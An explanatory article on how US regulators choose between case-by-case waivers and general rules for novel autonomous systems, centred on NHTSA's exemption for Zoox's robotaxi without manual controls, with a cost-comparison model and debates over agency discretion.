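# Case-by-case waivers and categorical rules for novel autonomous systems

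## What waivers and categorical rules are

When a new kind of autonomous machine does not fit existing safety law, a regulator has two main ways to let it operate. A waiver gives a named party permission to depart from a legal requirement. A categorical rule sets a requirement or grants a permission for everyone in a defined class, without individual approval. US agencies have used both, most visibly for commercial drones and cars without driver controls.

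Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi that fits existing rules poorly. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors because no human drives it. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, the federal brake standard in the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires service brakes to be operated by a foot control and warning lamps to be in clear view of the driver. A car without a brake pedal could therefore fail the standard even if it stopped in as short a distance as any other car.

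Zoox at first maintained that it needed nobody's permission. In June 2022 it certified the car itself, as US manufacturers do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS), inspected the car and reported "multiple noncompliances", according to InsideEVs. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox still called its reading of the standards reasonable, but asked for an exemption to run a demonstration service without fares. NHTSA granted it, and Zoox then applied to operate commercially. In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) excused the car from parts of eight standards for two years. The law firm Baker Donelson describes this as the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls. The eight standards cover defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and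 two aspects of occupant protection. None of them concerns steering wheels, and Zoox noted in its letter that NHTSA had already accepted that a car need not have a driver's seat or every manual control.

While NHTSA considered the application, it was also working on a categorical rule. In June 2026 it proposed to rewrite Standard No. 135 so that the pedal requirement applies only to vehicles with manual controls. The stopping distances would not change, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Any manufacturer could then build and certify a car without a pedal. The agency expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once this change and related changes to other standards are final, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements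 for AVs*.

### Waivers, permits and licences

Agencies do not use "waiver" and "exemption" consistently. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, used "waiver" where Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone from a rule, and "exemption" where the authority is only implied. But the permission that Zoox received is usually called an exemption, even though Congress expressly authorised it. It is simpler to use "waiver" for all such permissions and "exemption" for a waiver under a statute or programme that uses that name, such as Part 555, the vehicle regulation that Zoox used, or Section 333, a 2012 provision for drones.

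A waiver applies to future conduct. Deciding not to pursue a known violation is an enforcement choice, which ACUS left out of its recommendation. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2018) studied both as "nonenforcement" and found that agencies differ enormously in how much of it they do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes hundreds and sometimes thousands of formal nonenforcement decisions a year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had set up two formal programmes, but had used one once and the other never.

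A permit is harder to tell apart from a waiver. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, under a statute and subject to review in court, to do what the statute would otherwise prohibit. Many waivers would meet that definition. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, covers both under the word "license", which includes permits, certificates, approvals, statutory exemptions and any "other form of permission". In everyday use, a licence is a permit to do a particular activity, such as flying an aircraft.

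In practice, a waiver differs from a permit because it excuses the holder from the underlying requirement. A factory with a discharge permit complies with pollution law by holding the permit and staying within its limits. Zoox does not meet the pedal requirement in Standard No. 135, but it has permission not to.

Permits can cover whole classes too. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit, the activity is prohibited until the agency approves a particular applicant. Under a general permit the agency approves a category in advance, and anyone in the category may go ahead unless the agency withdraws approval. That makes a general permit a categorical rule in all but name, with the difference that the agency can still pull one holder back for a closer look. The Administrative Procedure Act also separates the procedures. An agency reaches a waiver by adjudication, which ends in an "order"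 about one case, and it reaches a categorical rule by "rule making". (The Act's own definition of a rule is wider, and includes such things as setting the future rates of a single company.)

A waiver presupposes a rule, since an agency can release a firm only from a requirement that already binds it. The reach of a waiver scheme therefore depends on what the old rules cover. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, drives. Waymo's current cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, does not need the federal approval that Zoox needed, as Transport Topics pointed out in *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The two companies' software does much the same job, but NHTSA could set conditions on Zoox's operations because Zoox's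 cars lack those controls. NHTSA has only its general powers over Waymo, chiefly to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

If an agency repeatedly waives the same requirement, that requirement probably no longer suits current conditions. ACUS and Nielson both advise agencies to treat such a pattern as a reason to change the law for everyone.

### Three defaults

How much a waiver accomplishes depends on the default, meaning the legal position of a new system before anyone applies for anything.

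Commercial drone flights in the United States were prohibited by default until a general rule took effect in August 2016. The FAA classed a drone as an aircraft and the person controlling it as its pilot, so all aviation rules applied, including some that a drone could not satisfy. Under a 2007 policy, the FAA required civil operators to hold an airworthiness certificate, but it was issuing only experimental certificates, which did not allow flying for hire. Government bodies had a separate route, and the agency had approved more than 50 of their requests in two years. An internal notice from the FAA (2009) stated that no person may operate a drone in the national airspace "without specific authority". Exemptions later became another route, as the law firm Alan Armstrong Law explained in *FAA Director of Flight Standards Service Issues Notice Relating to Enforcement/ Education*. In practice,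 a company that wanted to sell aerial photographs could enter the market only with an exemption, and had to wait its turn for one.

The default rule for cars is more permissive. A manufacturer may sell a new model without prior approval if it meets the standards. The U.S. Code (2009) forbids the sale of a vehicle that does not comply or that lacks a certificate of compliance, but the manufacturer issues that certificate itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), it may not do so if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false. With self-certification, the government checks cars after they are built, as it did with Zoox. A waiver has a narrower effect for cars than it had for drones, because it lifts particular requirements and leaves all the other standards in force.

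Medical devices face a third default, under which US law bars most new kinds from sale until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises them. A device with no comparable predecessor automatically falls into the highest risk class. Its maker must either obtain full premarket approval or persuade the agency to put the device in a lower class. Makers of devices that closely resemble existing ones have a shorter route, and most low-risk devices need no review at all. As under the old drone regime, a novel product stays off the market until an agency acts. But FDA authorisation is the ordinary way to comply with device law, with a settled standard of evidence and a large staff to apply it, whereas a drone operator who petitioned the FAA in 2014 was asking the agency to set aside rules written for crewed aircraft.

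The FDA already reviews novel devices one by one, so it has less need for waivers to admit them. It does grant some, such as the investigational device exemption, which allows a company to use an unapproved device in a clinical study. Breakthrough designation is a form of expedited review, not a waiver, though the two are often mentioned together. It gives earlier advice and priority review to makers of promising devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. Designation alone does not allow them to sell the devices, which must still meet the same legal standard for authorisation.

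The FDA faces the same pressures as the other two agencies, with little early evidence and companies that want to move quickly. Unlike the waiver schemes, its breakthrough programme speeds up review and leaves the requirement unchanged. This may be enough for a regulator whose main problem is delay. But if a product cannot meet the requirement, as when a car with no driver must have a brake pedal, faster review only leads to an earlier refusal.

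### Why autonomous systems strain both instruments

Autonomous systems are hard to handle with either waivers or general rules, largely because the existing requirements were designed around a human operator. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, NHTSA admitted that many of its standards specify hardware suited to "the technology of the 1970s or 1980s". In a 2018 request for comments, it noted that some of its tests need a human test driver who can follow instructions, or a steering wheel for a machine to turn. The current brake standard measures stopping distance from when someone applies force to the brake control.

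To take the driver out of such a rule, NHTSA has to decide which requirements to drop, which to change and which to replace. Wipers and defrosters are the easy case because they exist to give a driver a clear view, and NHTSA expects no loss of safety from dropping them in cars without manual controls. A brake warning lamp is still useful, and the agency has proposed to put it where every passenger can see it. *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that for mirrors and backup cameras NHTSA plans something closer to a new requirement, on whether the vehicle can detect the test objects. The work is slow. NHTSA revised its crash-protection standards for driverless cars in 2022, and four years later it had to put two of them back on the agenda to deal with sun visors. With a waiver, the agency can make these decisions for one vehicle that it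 can examine, but with a categorical rule it has to make them for vehicles that nobody has designed yet.

Software poses a different problem because it changes after the agency has made its decision. Transport Topics reported that Zoox recently recalled its software over how its cars drove in heavy smoke. A waiver that covers one version goes out of date with the next update, but a fresh application for every update would create too much paperwork for both sides. In the Zoox grant, NHTSA tried a compromise by using operational authorizations, which set the conditions under which the exempted vehicles may run and which the agency can revise as the technology matures. A general rule can avoid this problem if it specifies how the system must perform, but NHTSA does not yet have the tests this would require. Sidley found that work on them was at the pre-rule stage, with even a proposal far off.

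Novel systems also lack an operating record. Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles when it received permission to deploy up to 5,000, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). US roads see a little over one death for every hundred million miles of driving, so a fleet of 105 could run for years without a fatal crash whether or not it was safer than human drivers. If an agency requires a solid statistical record before it permits anything, it is requiring evidence that can only be collected after it gives permission. If it writes a general rule before it has that evidence, it extends the risk of permitting an unproven system to every manufacturer.

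### How to judge a regime

Three questions can be put to any of these regimes: how long applicants wait, what the regulator learns, and what happens to safety.

The length of the wait for an exemption depends heavily on when the count starts. Zoox submitted its commercial application on 22 August 2025, according to NHTSA's Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), and the exemption took effect on 31 July 2026, a little over eleven months later. Counted from the day the company first certified the car, the wait was about four years, although Zoox had cars on public roads for part of that time. Neither figure includes companies that looked at the process and never applied.

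A waiver can serve as a trial for a later rule, so what the regulator learns from it matters. Biber and Ruhl point out that specific permits give an agency information about applicants and the harms and benefits of their activities, which it can combine across cases; general permits provide less. But others may not see what the agency learns. Zoox requested confidential treatment for parts of its application, and the public file contains redacted versions. A regulator is also limited in how much it can ask for when participation is voluntary. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, under which companies would report and disclose data in exchange for possible exemptions. According to Crowell & Moring, manufacturers responded that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of participating. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join.

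Safety is the hardest of the three. NHTSA granted the Zoox exemption on the basis that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies with every standard. Testing that prediction requires crash data from the exempted fleet and a suitable comparison group, such as human drivers or automated cars with pedals. Waiting also makes people less safe whenever the new system would have been safer than the one they use in the meantime, and the agency usually has to decide before it can know whether that is so.

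## Choosing between a general rule and case-by-case permission

NHTSA reviewed Zoox's application while it was also drafting rules that would make such applications unnecessary. An agency with a small staff will want to know in advance whether reviewing applications or writing rules is the better use of its time. The usual starting point is the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's economic analysis of laws in general.

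### Kaplow's cost comparison

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. A lawmaker works this out in advance for a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court works it out after the driver has acted for a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, so a rule can be a single number or fill a hundred pages.

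The timing determines who does the work and how often. To set a speed limit, the lawmaker has to study roads, traffic and crashes once. With a standard, each court has to do a little of that study in each case, and each driver has to guess what a court would decide. Rules therefore usually take more work to create than standards, but less to interpret and apply. Since the work of creating a rule does not grow with the number of people it covers, the choice depends mainly on how often the command will apply. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which also favours rules.

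With a waiver, as with a standard, the agency applies a general test to one party's facts, but it does so before the party acts. The applicant therefore does not have to guess what a court will decide later, though it has to prepare a petition and wait for an answer. Otherwise the costs follow the pattern Kaplow described, low at the start and high for each case.

The comparison can be put as a formula. Let R be the cost of writing the rule, w the cost of reviewing one application, and c the cost of checking one party's compliance under the rule. For N applicants, waivers cost wN and the rule costs R + cN. The two are equal when

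N = R / (w − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that writing a rule takes 20,000 staff hours, or about ten people for a year, reviewing a waiver application takes 40 hours, and checking compliance with the rule takes 2. The rule then saves 38 hours per application, so it breaks even at 20,000 / 38, or about 526 applications. With 500 applicants, waivers take slightly less time, at 20,000 hours against 21,000 for the rule. With 1,000 applicants, waivers take 40,000 hours and the rule takes 22,000.

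The break-even point depends heavily on w, the time needed to review each application. If the system is so unusual that each review takes 400 hours, the rule breaks even after about 50 applications. If the agency issues summary grants to applicants who closely resemble earlier ones, and cuts each review to 10 hours, the break-even point rises to 2,500. An agency that becomes good at processing waivers therefore has less budgetary reason to replace them with a rule.

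Applicants spend time on waivers too. Suppose that each applicant spends 100 hours on its petition and would need only 10 to read and follow a rule. A rule then saves the agency and the applicant 128 hours per case between them, instead of the 38 saved by the agency alone, and the break-even point falls to about 156 cases. An agency that counts only its own hours will probably keep a waiver scheme going for too long.

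### Counting the right applications

N should include only the applications that the rule would make unnecessary over the years it is likely to last. An agency's total number of requests can be a poor guide to N. Nielson surveyed nine US agencies in 2017 and found that the number of requests varied widely between them. The table shows six of these agencies.

| Agency | Requests a year | Share granted |
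|---|---|---|
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (exemptions) | about 16,000 | 70–85%, depending on type |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (exemptions) | about 1,100 | just under 60% |
| FAA (exemptions, excluding drones) | 400–500 | about 75% |
| Employee Benefits Security Administration | usually under 100 | few |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | about 50 | about 36% |
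| Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau | under 25 | about 85% |

The FAA's 400 to 500 requests concern many different regulations, so no single new rule would make most of them unnecessary. The mine safety agency received 64 petitions in 2014. Even if all had asked for the same thing, reaching 526 at that rate would have taken more than eight years.

Some applicants still need a waiver under a general rule. After the FAA published its rule for small commercial drones in 2016, it received more than 16,000 further drone requests, according to its answers to Nielson. If a quarter of the parties a rule covers still must apply individually, the rule saves the review cost only for the other three quarters, and the break-even point in the example rises from 526 to about 702.

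### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds only if the agency writes the right rule the first time, which it may not do with a new technology. A mistake in a waiver affects only one fleet, and the agency can correct it in the next decision, but a mistake in a rule affects everyone in the class until the agency amends it. By then, manufacturers may have designed products and built factories around it. If there is an even chance that the agency will have to repeat the whole rulemaking, the expected time for the rule is 30,000 hours, and the break-even point rises to about 789. Injuries under a rule that is too lax, or the loss of useful products under one that is too strict, could matter far more than these hours of paperwork.

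Waivers also produce information, which offsets part of the work of reviewing them, but the value of that information falls as similar cases accumulate. Nielson gives an example from mining, where the rules do not ordinarily permit blowing dust off miners with pressurised air. An outside company built a machine that did this safely, and the mine safety agency began to approve it readily. The agency presumably learned a good deal about the machine from the first petition but could have learned little from later ones, which a rule permitting the machine would have made unnecessary.

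The harm from delay is harder to estimate because waivers and rules delay different people. With waivers, the first applicant can start once the agency finishes one review, which takes about nine months on average at the mine safety agency. With a rule, everyone waits until the rule is final, and nobody has to wait after that. How much a firm loses by waiting depends on what it may do without permission. A firm that may not operate at all loses more than a carmaker that can sell a version with pedals in the meantime.

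Delay under waivers also depends on capacity, but the formula places no limit on staff hours. Ten reviewers who each work 1,800 hours a year can finish 450 reviews of 40 hours. If 600 applications arrive each year, the backlog grows by 150 a year, and after four years a new applicant waits 16 months. If Congress does not pay for more reviewers, the agency will have to shorten the reviews or write a rule, regardless of the break-even calculation.

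Finally, the formula treats applicants as alike. Coal mine operators must keep a protective zone 300 feet across around oil and gas wells, because mining can cause sparks. An operator that wants to mine closer must show that its plan would be just as safe, and whether it is depends on the mine. If the agency reduced the distance for everyone, the new figure would be too lax for some mines and too strict for others. The agency could write a rule that distinguished many kinds of mine, but that would raise R, and each provision would apply to fewer cases.

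Some rules need few waivers. Officials at the mine safety agency told Nielson that they receive few petitions, partly because mining technology changes slowly and partly because many of their standards specify a result and leave the method open. Regulators of driverless cars deal with faster-changing technology, and fewer of their standards leave the method open.

### Arguments about discretion

Critics of waivers tend to worry more about the power waivers give officials than about the staff hours they take. The legal scholar Richard Epstein makes this case in *Government by Waiver*, published in National Affairs. He argues that when Congress passes broad, vaguely worded statutes, powerful interests will demand exceptions. Officials may grant them, or may exempt a firm only if it gives up a legal protection it would otherwise have. Epstein also argues, in Nielson's account, that agencies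 may regulate too strictly because they know they can waive the requirement later. Firms then depend on the goodwill of officials and will hesitate to oppose them.

NHTSA's brake-pedal requirement is far older than the robotaxi, so the agency did not write it to gain leverage over Zoox. The worry about trading waivers for concessions is more relevant, since NHTSA could set conditions only because Zoox needed an exemption. Whether such a trade is an abuse depends on the condition. Nielson suggests asking what the agency gets in return for a waiver and whether it falls within the agency's legal authority. By that test, NHTSA could easily justify requiring crash reports from an exempted fleet, but not a promise to build a factory in a particular state.

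Equal treatment is a separate concern, since an honest agency can still be inconsistent. Nielson describes a 2008 case in which the Federal Communications Commission excused a company for filing a complaint late. The company had sent one cheque instead of two, and its fee was five dollars short. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the waiver, holding that the agency had to explain what the special circumstances were and why an exception served the public interest, partly so that other parties would know what to expect. Without that explanation, the agency could excuse the parties it liked. In 2014 the same court allowed the commission to waive a hearing-aid requirement for some phone companies and refuse others, because the commission had explained that the others had not tried hard enough to comply.

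Two agencies defended flexibility when Nielson asked them about the 2008 ruling. The Employee Benefits Security Administration replied that an application may depend on one small detail, and that rigid criteria could lead it to grant bad applications and refuse good ones. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, said it could not foresee every situation that might justify a waiver. It added that its discretion is narrower than a general power to act in the public interest, because it must find that safety under the waiver would probably be at least as good as without it. This argument about narrower discretion seems the better answer for safety regulators. An equivalent-safety test still requires judgement, but an official who wants to favour a friend must justify the waiver in terms that an engineer can check.

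The evidence on actual favouritism is limited. Every agency that answered Nielson's question about outside influence said that outsiders do not generally take part in these decisions. Agencies also seldom grant waivers that nobody has requested, which Nielson considers a good sign because an agency that can act on its own initiative has more room to pursue political ends. But both findings rest on self-reports from the nine agencies that chose to respond. Grant rates are also inconclusive. The trucking agency grants virtually all requests for its short-term waivers, which could mean that it is lenient or that weak applicants do not apply. The mine safety agency's low rate partly reflects petitions that mines withdrew after finding another solution.

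Waivers may favour firms that can afford lawyers. At the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, larger manufacturers apply more often, though this may be because small ones need fewer exceptions. The FAA receives applications from both large and small companies. Cost may also explain why companies hardly used the two programmes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Officials there did not know the reason, but Nielson thinks companies may not have wanted to pay for the first application or expose themselves to public scrutiny. The first applicant in any scheme pays to establish a precedent that its competitors can use.

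Informal leniency favours well-connected firms more than formal waivers do. Velikonja (2018), in *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, argues that the system favours well-connected parties if courts can review a decision not to enforce the law only when the agency has announced it publicly. An agency can quietly tell a few firms that it will leave them alone, but it cannot do this with a large group. Competitors can at least read and cite a formal waiver on a public docket. Rulemaking also favours large firms, which can pay for the studies and legal comments that shape a rule, but a small firm benefits from the final text even if it took no part in writing it.

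Courts provide limited accountability for waivers. They can generally review a waiver, but only if someone with legal standing sues. The successful applicant has no reason to sue, and a member of the public may struggle to show that the waiver injures them personally. FAA officials recalled only one such lawsuit, which ended without a formal decision.

Regular reporting can fill some of the gap. FMCSA's *Waivers, Exemptions, and Pilot Programs Report to Congress* lists the trucking agency's waivers. Iowa requires a more useful report. Under the rule reproduced in the Iowa Legislature's *Summary reports* (2019), a state office must report twice a year how many times it granted or denied a waiver of each rule, and why. It must also explain, if practicable, how far the waivers have affected the rule's general application. The report goes to a committee that reviews the state's rules, which can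 then see how often the office waives a rule and ask for a new one.

### When exceptions become policy

After the oil embargo of 1973, the US government controlled the price and distribution of oil, and firms that suffered unusual hardship under the controls could apply for an exception. Peter Schuck's *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (Duke Law Journal, 1984) examines how officials came to make energy policy through this exceptions process.

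When an office decides what counts as hardship for one refinery, it largely decides it for every similar refinery, because their lawyers will cite the decision. The office can then follow its precedents, in effect writing a rule without the public procedures for making one, or ignore them and treat similar firms differently. Any busy waiver scheme has this problem. Publishing the decisions helps outsiders understand the policy, but they still have to piece it together from individual cases, and firms that did not apply had no say in it.

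Barron and Rakoff (2013), in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, are much more comfortable with policy of this kind. "Big waiver" is their name for a power to set aside major requirements that Congress has passed. Their main examples are the No Child Left Behind Act, which set targets for schools, and the Affordable Care Act, which reformed health insurance. In the more familiar kind of delegation, Congress states a broad goal and an agency fills in the details, whereas with big waiver Congress writes the details and lets the agency undo them. Barron and Rakoff argue that Congress can then commit itself to a specific scheme without being stuck with it if conditions change and legislators cannot agree on an amendment. *Administrative Forbearance* makes a related argument, that Congress may know enough to write a first draft but expect an agency to learn how to narrow it.

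This is an attractive argument for new technology, where any first draft is likely to be wrong. But it depends on how Congress limits the power. The law professor Shane (2013), in *"Big Waiver" as a Constructive New Tool of the Administrative State*, was mostly persuaded, but gave as a glaring example of a bad waiver the Real ID Act, which let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive every other federal statute to build a border fence. Shane asks students whether the Secretary could legally have built it with undocumented labour. Another reply, *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, calls Barron and Rakoff's reliance on James Landis, an early defender of expert agencies, misguided. As its title suggests, it looks for a better justification of such powers rather than calling for their abolition.

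The power to let one company sell a car without a brake pedal is far smaller than any of these. Critics objected that the border-fence waiver had almost no limits, whereas a vehicle exemption covers named requirements and has to pass a safety test. But Barron and Rakoff's argument does apply to the regulator's own rules. An agency can write a specific rule earlier if it can reliably release people from the parts that turn out badly.

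### What the Administrative Conference recommended

Nielson first wrote up the survey as a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which adopted nine recommendations in December 2017. ACUS accepts that waivers are useful, and advises agencies to consider letting parties apply for them by showing that they will achieve the same purpose as full compliance. It says agencies should set standards and procedures as far as practicable, and publish them. They should also treat similar parties alike unless there are extenuating circumstances, state how long each waiver lasts, and give written reasons. ACUS also advises agencies to consider inviting public comment before they settle the standards and again before they approve individual waivers.

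These safeguards answer many of the complaints about discretion, but they take time. If public comment and written reasons add 20 hours to each review in the earlier example, w rises to 60 and the break-even point falls from 526 to about 345, so an agency that adds them should replace waivers with a rule sooner. The FAA limits the extra work by publishing summaries in the Federal Register mainly for requests that are novel or significant. This is a sensible compromise if the first decision settles the later ones, but less so if officials are too quick to treat requests as routine.

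ACUS also advises agencies to draft rules so that waivers are not routinely needed, and suggests that Congress consider changing the law if the obstacle is in a statute. Neither ACUS nor Nielson says how many similar grants should lead an agency to revise a rule. An agency could calculate a number from estimates of R, w and c before it opens the scheme, and announce that it will conduct a review when grants reach that number.

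### A decision procedure

A regulator faced with a new kind of system could work through the choice in this order:

1. Estimate how many similar applications will arrive over the likely life of a rule, and work out the break-even point with the applicants' costs included. If the expected number is well below it, grant waivers.
2. If the number is well above it, check whether the applicants are alike in the respects that matter for safety. If the answer turns on local facts, as with coal mines near gas wells, keep to waivers and publish the criteria.
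3. If the applicants are alike, try to write down the test that a good reviewer would apply. If the agency can do this now, and could correct a mistake before it did serious harm, it should write the rule and keep a waiver route for unusual cases.
4. If many similar applicants are coming and the agency cannot yet write the test, grant waivers, collect the evidence that the test requires, and set a date for replacing them.

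Commercial drones make a strong case for a general rule, since operators filed thousands of exemption petitions and many wanted to do much the same thing. The case for driverless vehicles is less clear. Few manufacturers have petitioned, which points towards waivers, but each petition takes a great deal of work, so fewer are needed to justify a rule.

Putting an expiry date on each waiver may produce more paperwork without leading to a general rule. Nielson reports that the hazardous materials agency receives more than 1,800 waiver requests a year under a programme with a two-year limit, and that almost half are renewals. It would be better to give the agency a deadline for proposing the rule, and to move it earlier if the number of similar grants passes the break-even point. The agency should also say what will happen to existing holders if it misses the deadline. If their waivers lapse,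 firms that have followed every condition will have to stop operating because the agency was late. If the waivers continue automatically, the holders lose nothing by the delay, and may prefer it if their competitors are kept out.

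## Setting the test for an exemption: vehicles without driver controls at NHTSA

An agency that grants waivers must decide what applicants have to prove. Safety regulators usually ask for equivalence, meaning the new machine must be at least as safe as one that complies with the rules. This is hard to apply because someone has to choose what to compare the machine with and which of its risks to count. NHTSA has faced these choices for cars without driver controls since General Motors (GM) applied in January 2018. It first approved such a car for commercial passenger service in July 2026.

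### The four grounds

Section 30113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows NHTSA to temporarily exempt vehicles from safety standards, and Part 555 of the agency's regulations sets out how to apply. An applicant needs at least one of four grounds, each with its own safety test and limits. The grounds are quoted in a July 2026 Federal Register notice.

| Ground | What the applicant must show | Limit on size | Longest term |
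|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, despite good-faith efforts to comply | Manufacturers of up to 10,000 vehicles a year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would help to develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would help to develop or test the vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
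| Overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

A firm with a new safety feature compares that feature with the standard it replaces. Under the overall-safety ground, which Zoox used in its application, a firm compares whole vehicles, so it can in principle offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another.

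Whichever ground it uses, the applicant must also persuade NHTSA that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the aims of the vehicle safety law. The agency must publish the application and invite comments, and it may attach any terms it considers appropriate to an exemption it grants. A manufacturer can apply to renew its exemption when it runs out.

The cap limits the harm if NHTSA misjudges an application. It also makes an exemption less valuable, since a manufacturer has to recover the cost of a new design from at most 5,000 vehicles over two years. Zoox has said its factory in Hayward, California, could eventually build 10,000 vehicles a year. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate did not pass its own version.

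The overall-safety ground requires that compliance "prevent" the firm from selling a car that is as safe as others. This is hard to show for Zoox, which could have fitted a brake pedal that nobody would use. The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions within the AFL-CIO, raised a similar objection when it opposed the application. It quoted NHTSA's guidance that exemptions are not meant for firms that merely find a standard inconvenient or at odds with their "preferred vehicle design".

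NHTSA nevertheless found that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling such a car. That makes sense if the agency takes Zoox's chosen design as given. This reading is generous to applicants, but a stricter one would leave little use for the overall-safety ground, since a manufacturer can nearly always add the missing part.

### Comparing a driverless car with the standards

To argue for equivalence, a firm has to separate the purpose of a requirement from the specified hardware, then show that its car serves that purpose in another way. Among the eight standards in the Zoox case, this is fairly simple for braking and much harder for rear visibility.

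Standard No. 135 regulates both how well a car brakes and how much effort braking takes from the driver. In its basic stopping test, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres with no more than 500 newtons of force on the pedal, so that an ordinary driver could make the same stop. Other tests check whether the car can stop after part of the brake system fails, and whether the parking brake holds it on a steep hill.

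Zoox's car has no pedal, and a computer operates the brakes, so the limit on pedal force protects no one. The stopping distances still matter, and an engineer can measure them from the moment the computer sends its command. The failure and parking tests apply in much the same way. If the car passes all these tests, there is a good case that its brakes are as safe as a compliant car's.

These tests don't measure whether the computer will send the command in time. A car could have excellent brakes and still hit a pedestrian its software failed to recognise. The standard has the same gap for conventional cars, whose drivers may not be paying attention, but the states separately test a person's eyesight, knowledge and driving before issuing a licence.

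Rear visibility is harder to separate from the driving system. Standard No. 111 requires mirrors and a backup camera. The camera must show the driver an area ten feet wide and twenty feet long directly behind the car, and the image must appear within two seconds after the car begins to back up. Testers place cylinders about as tall as a toddler in this area and check whether they are visible on the screen. The standard relies on the driver to look at the screen, recognise a child and stop, so it does not test those steps.

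Zoox's car doesn't need such a screen. Its sensors cover every side, and because it can travel equally well in either direction, the sensors that face forward on one trip may face backward on the next. If the comparison is between fields of view, the car probably does better than one with mirrors and a backup camera. MEMA (2026), a trade association for vehicle parts suppliers, made a similar argument in its comments on the application, saying that cameras used in place of mirrors can give a wider view and reduce blind spots.

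But a person still watches the images from those cameras. In a driverless car, the software has to recognise the child and stop, so a wide field of view replaces only part of what the mirrors and the driver provided together. A fully equivalent test would cover detection and response, which the driving system performs. NHTSA intends to include detection when it rewrites this standard, but the existing standard has no such test for Zoox to pass.

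The exemption also covers parts of two standards on occupant protection. NHTSA plans to update both to address sun visors and warning labels, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Conventional cars carry airbag warnings on their front sun visors, but Zoox's passengers sit in two rows facing each other, so there is no driver's seat or visor above it. Zoox filed an airbag label with its application. A passenger who can read the warning somewhere else is no worse off. Zoox still has to meet the parts of these standards that the exemption does not cover.

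NHTSA's Administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the systems on the Zoox car "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check all the evidence, because Zoox redacted parts of its application. MEMA supported the use of exemptions but asked the agency to state clearly how it judges equivalence for unusual designs and to use transparent, objective criteria. If an association whose members want to supply such cars finds the test unclear, other applicants probably do too.

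### What "equivalent" proves

NHTSA compared the Zoox car with a car that complies with all applicable standards. Since no standard covers the performance of a driving system, a compliant car's system could be excellent or poor. The equivalent-safety test therefore sets no minimum performance for Zoox's software, and it gives the agency no basis for demanding better software from Zoox than from Waymo, which needs no exemption.

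Morrison seemed to accept this limit. After praising the car's equipment, he said the agency still wanted to "make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". The finding of equivalence means that the car is no less safe for lacking the required equipment, but it does not establish that the car drives as well as a person.

Most recent problems with robotaxis concern how they drive. According to Claims Journal, robotaxis have driven around stopped school buses, entered construction zones and frozen at busy intersections. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Testing wipers, mirrors and brake pedals would not have caught any of these problems, and a car with all of these problems can still comply with every federal standard.

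NHTSA supervises the driving system after the exemption takes effect. The public-interest finding lets the agency ask about the software, and it questioned Zoox about the driving system and the company's operations. It can also set terms that require reports and restrict where the cars run, and Morrison said it could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. But these decisions rest on the agency's judgement, because neither the law nor the regulations specify how safe the software must be.

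The agency also expects to write the first federal standards for driving systems by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. It is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for those standards, and Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA also intends to use the data from Zoox's reports. Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, so the company may well need a renewal before there is any standard for its software.

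The Transportation Trades Department argued that NHTSA should write the standards first. It said Zoox's application was too vague about where and in what conditions the car could operate safely. It also worried that passengers might be trapped after a crash or system failure, and that attackers could interfere with the car remotely. It concluded that Zoox had not shown equivalent safety. The department's objections may be valid even though it represents transit workers, who have jobs at stake as well as an interest in safe roads.

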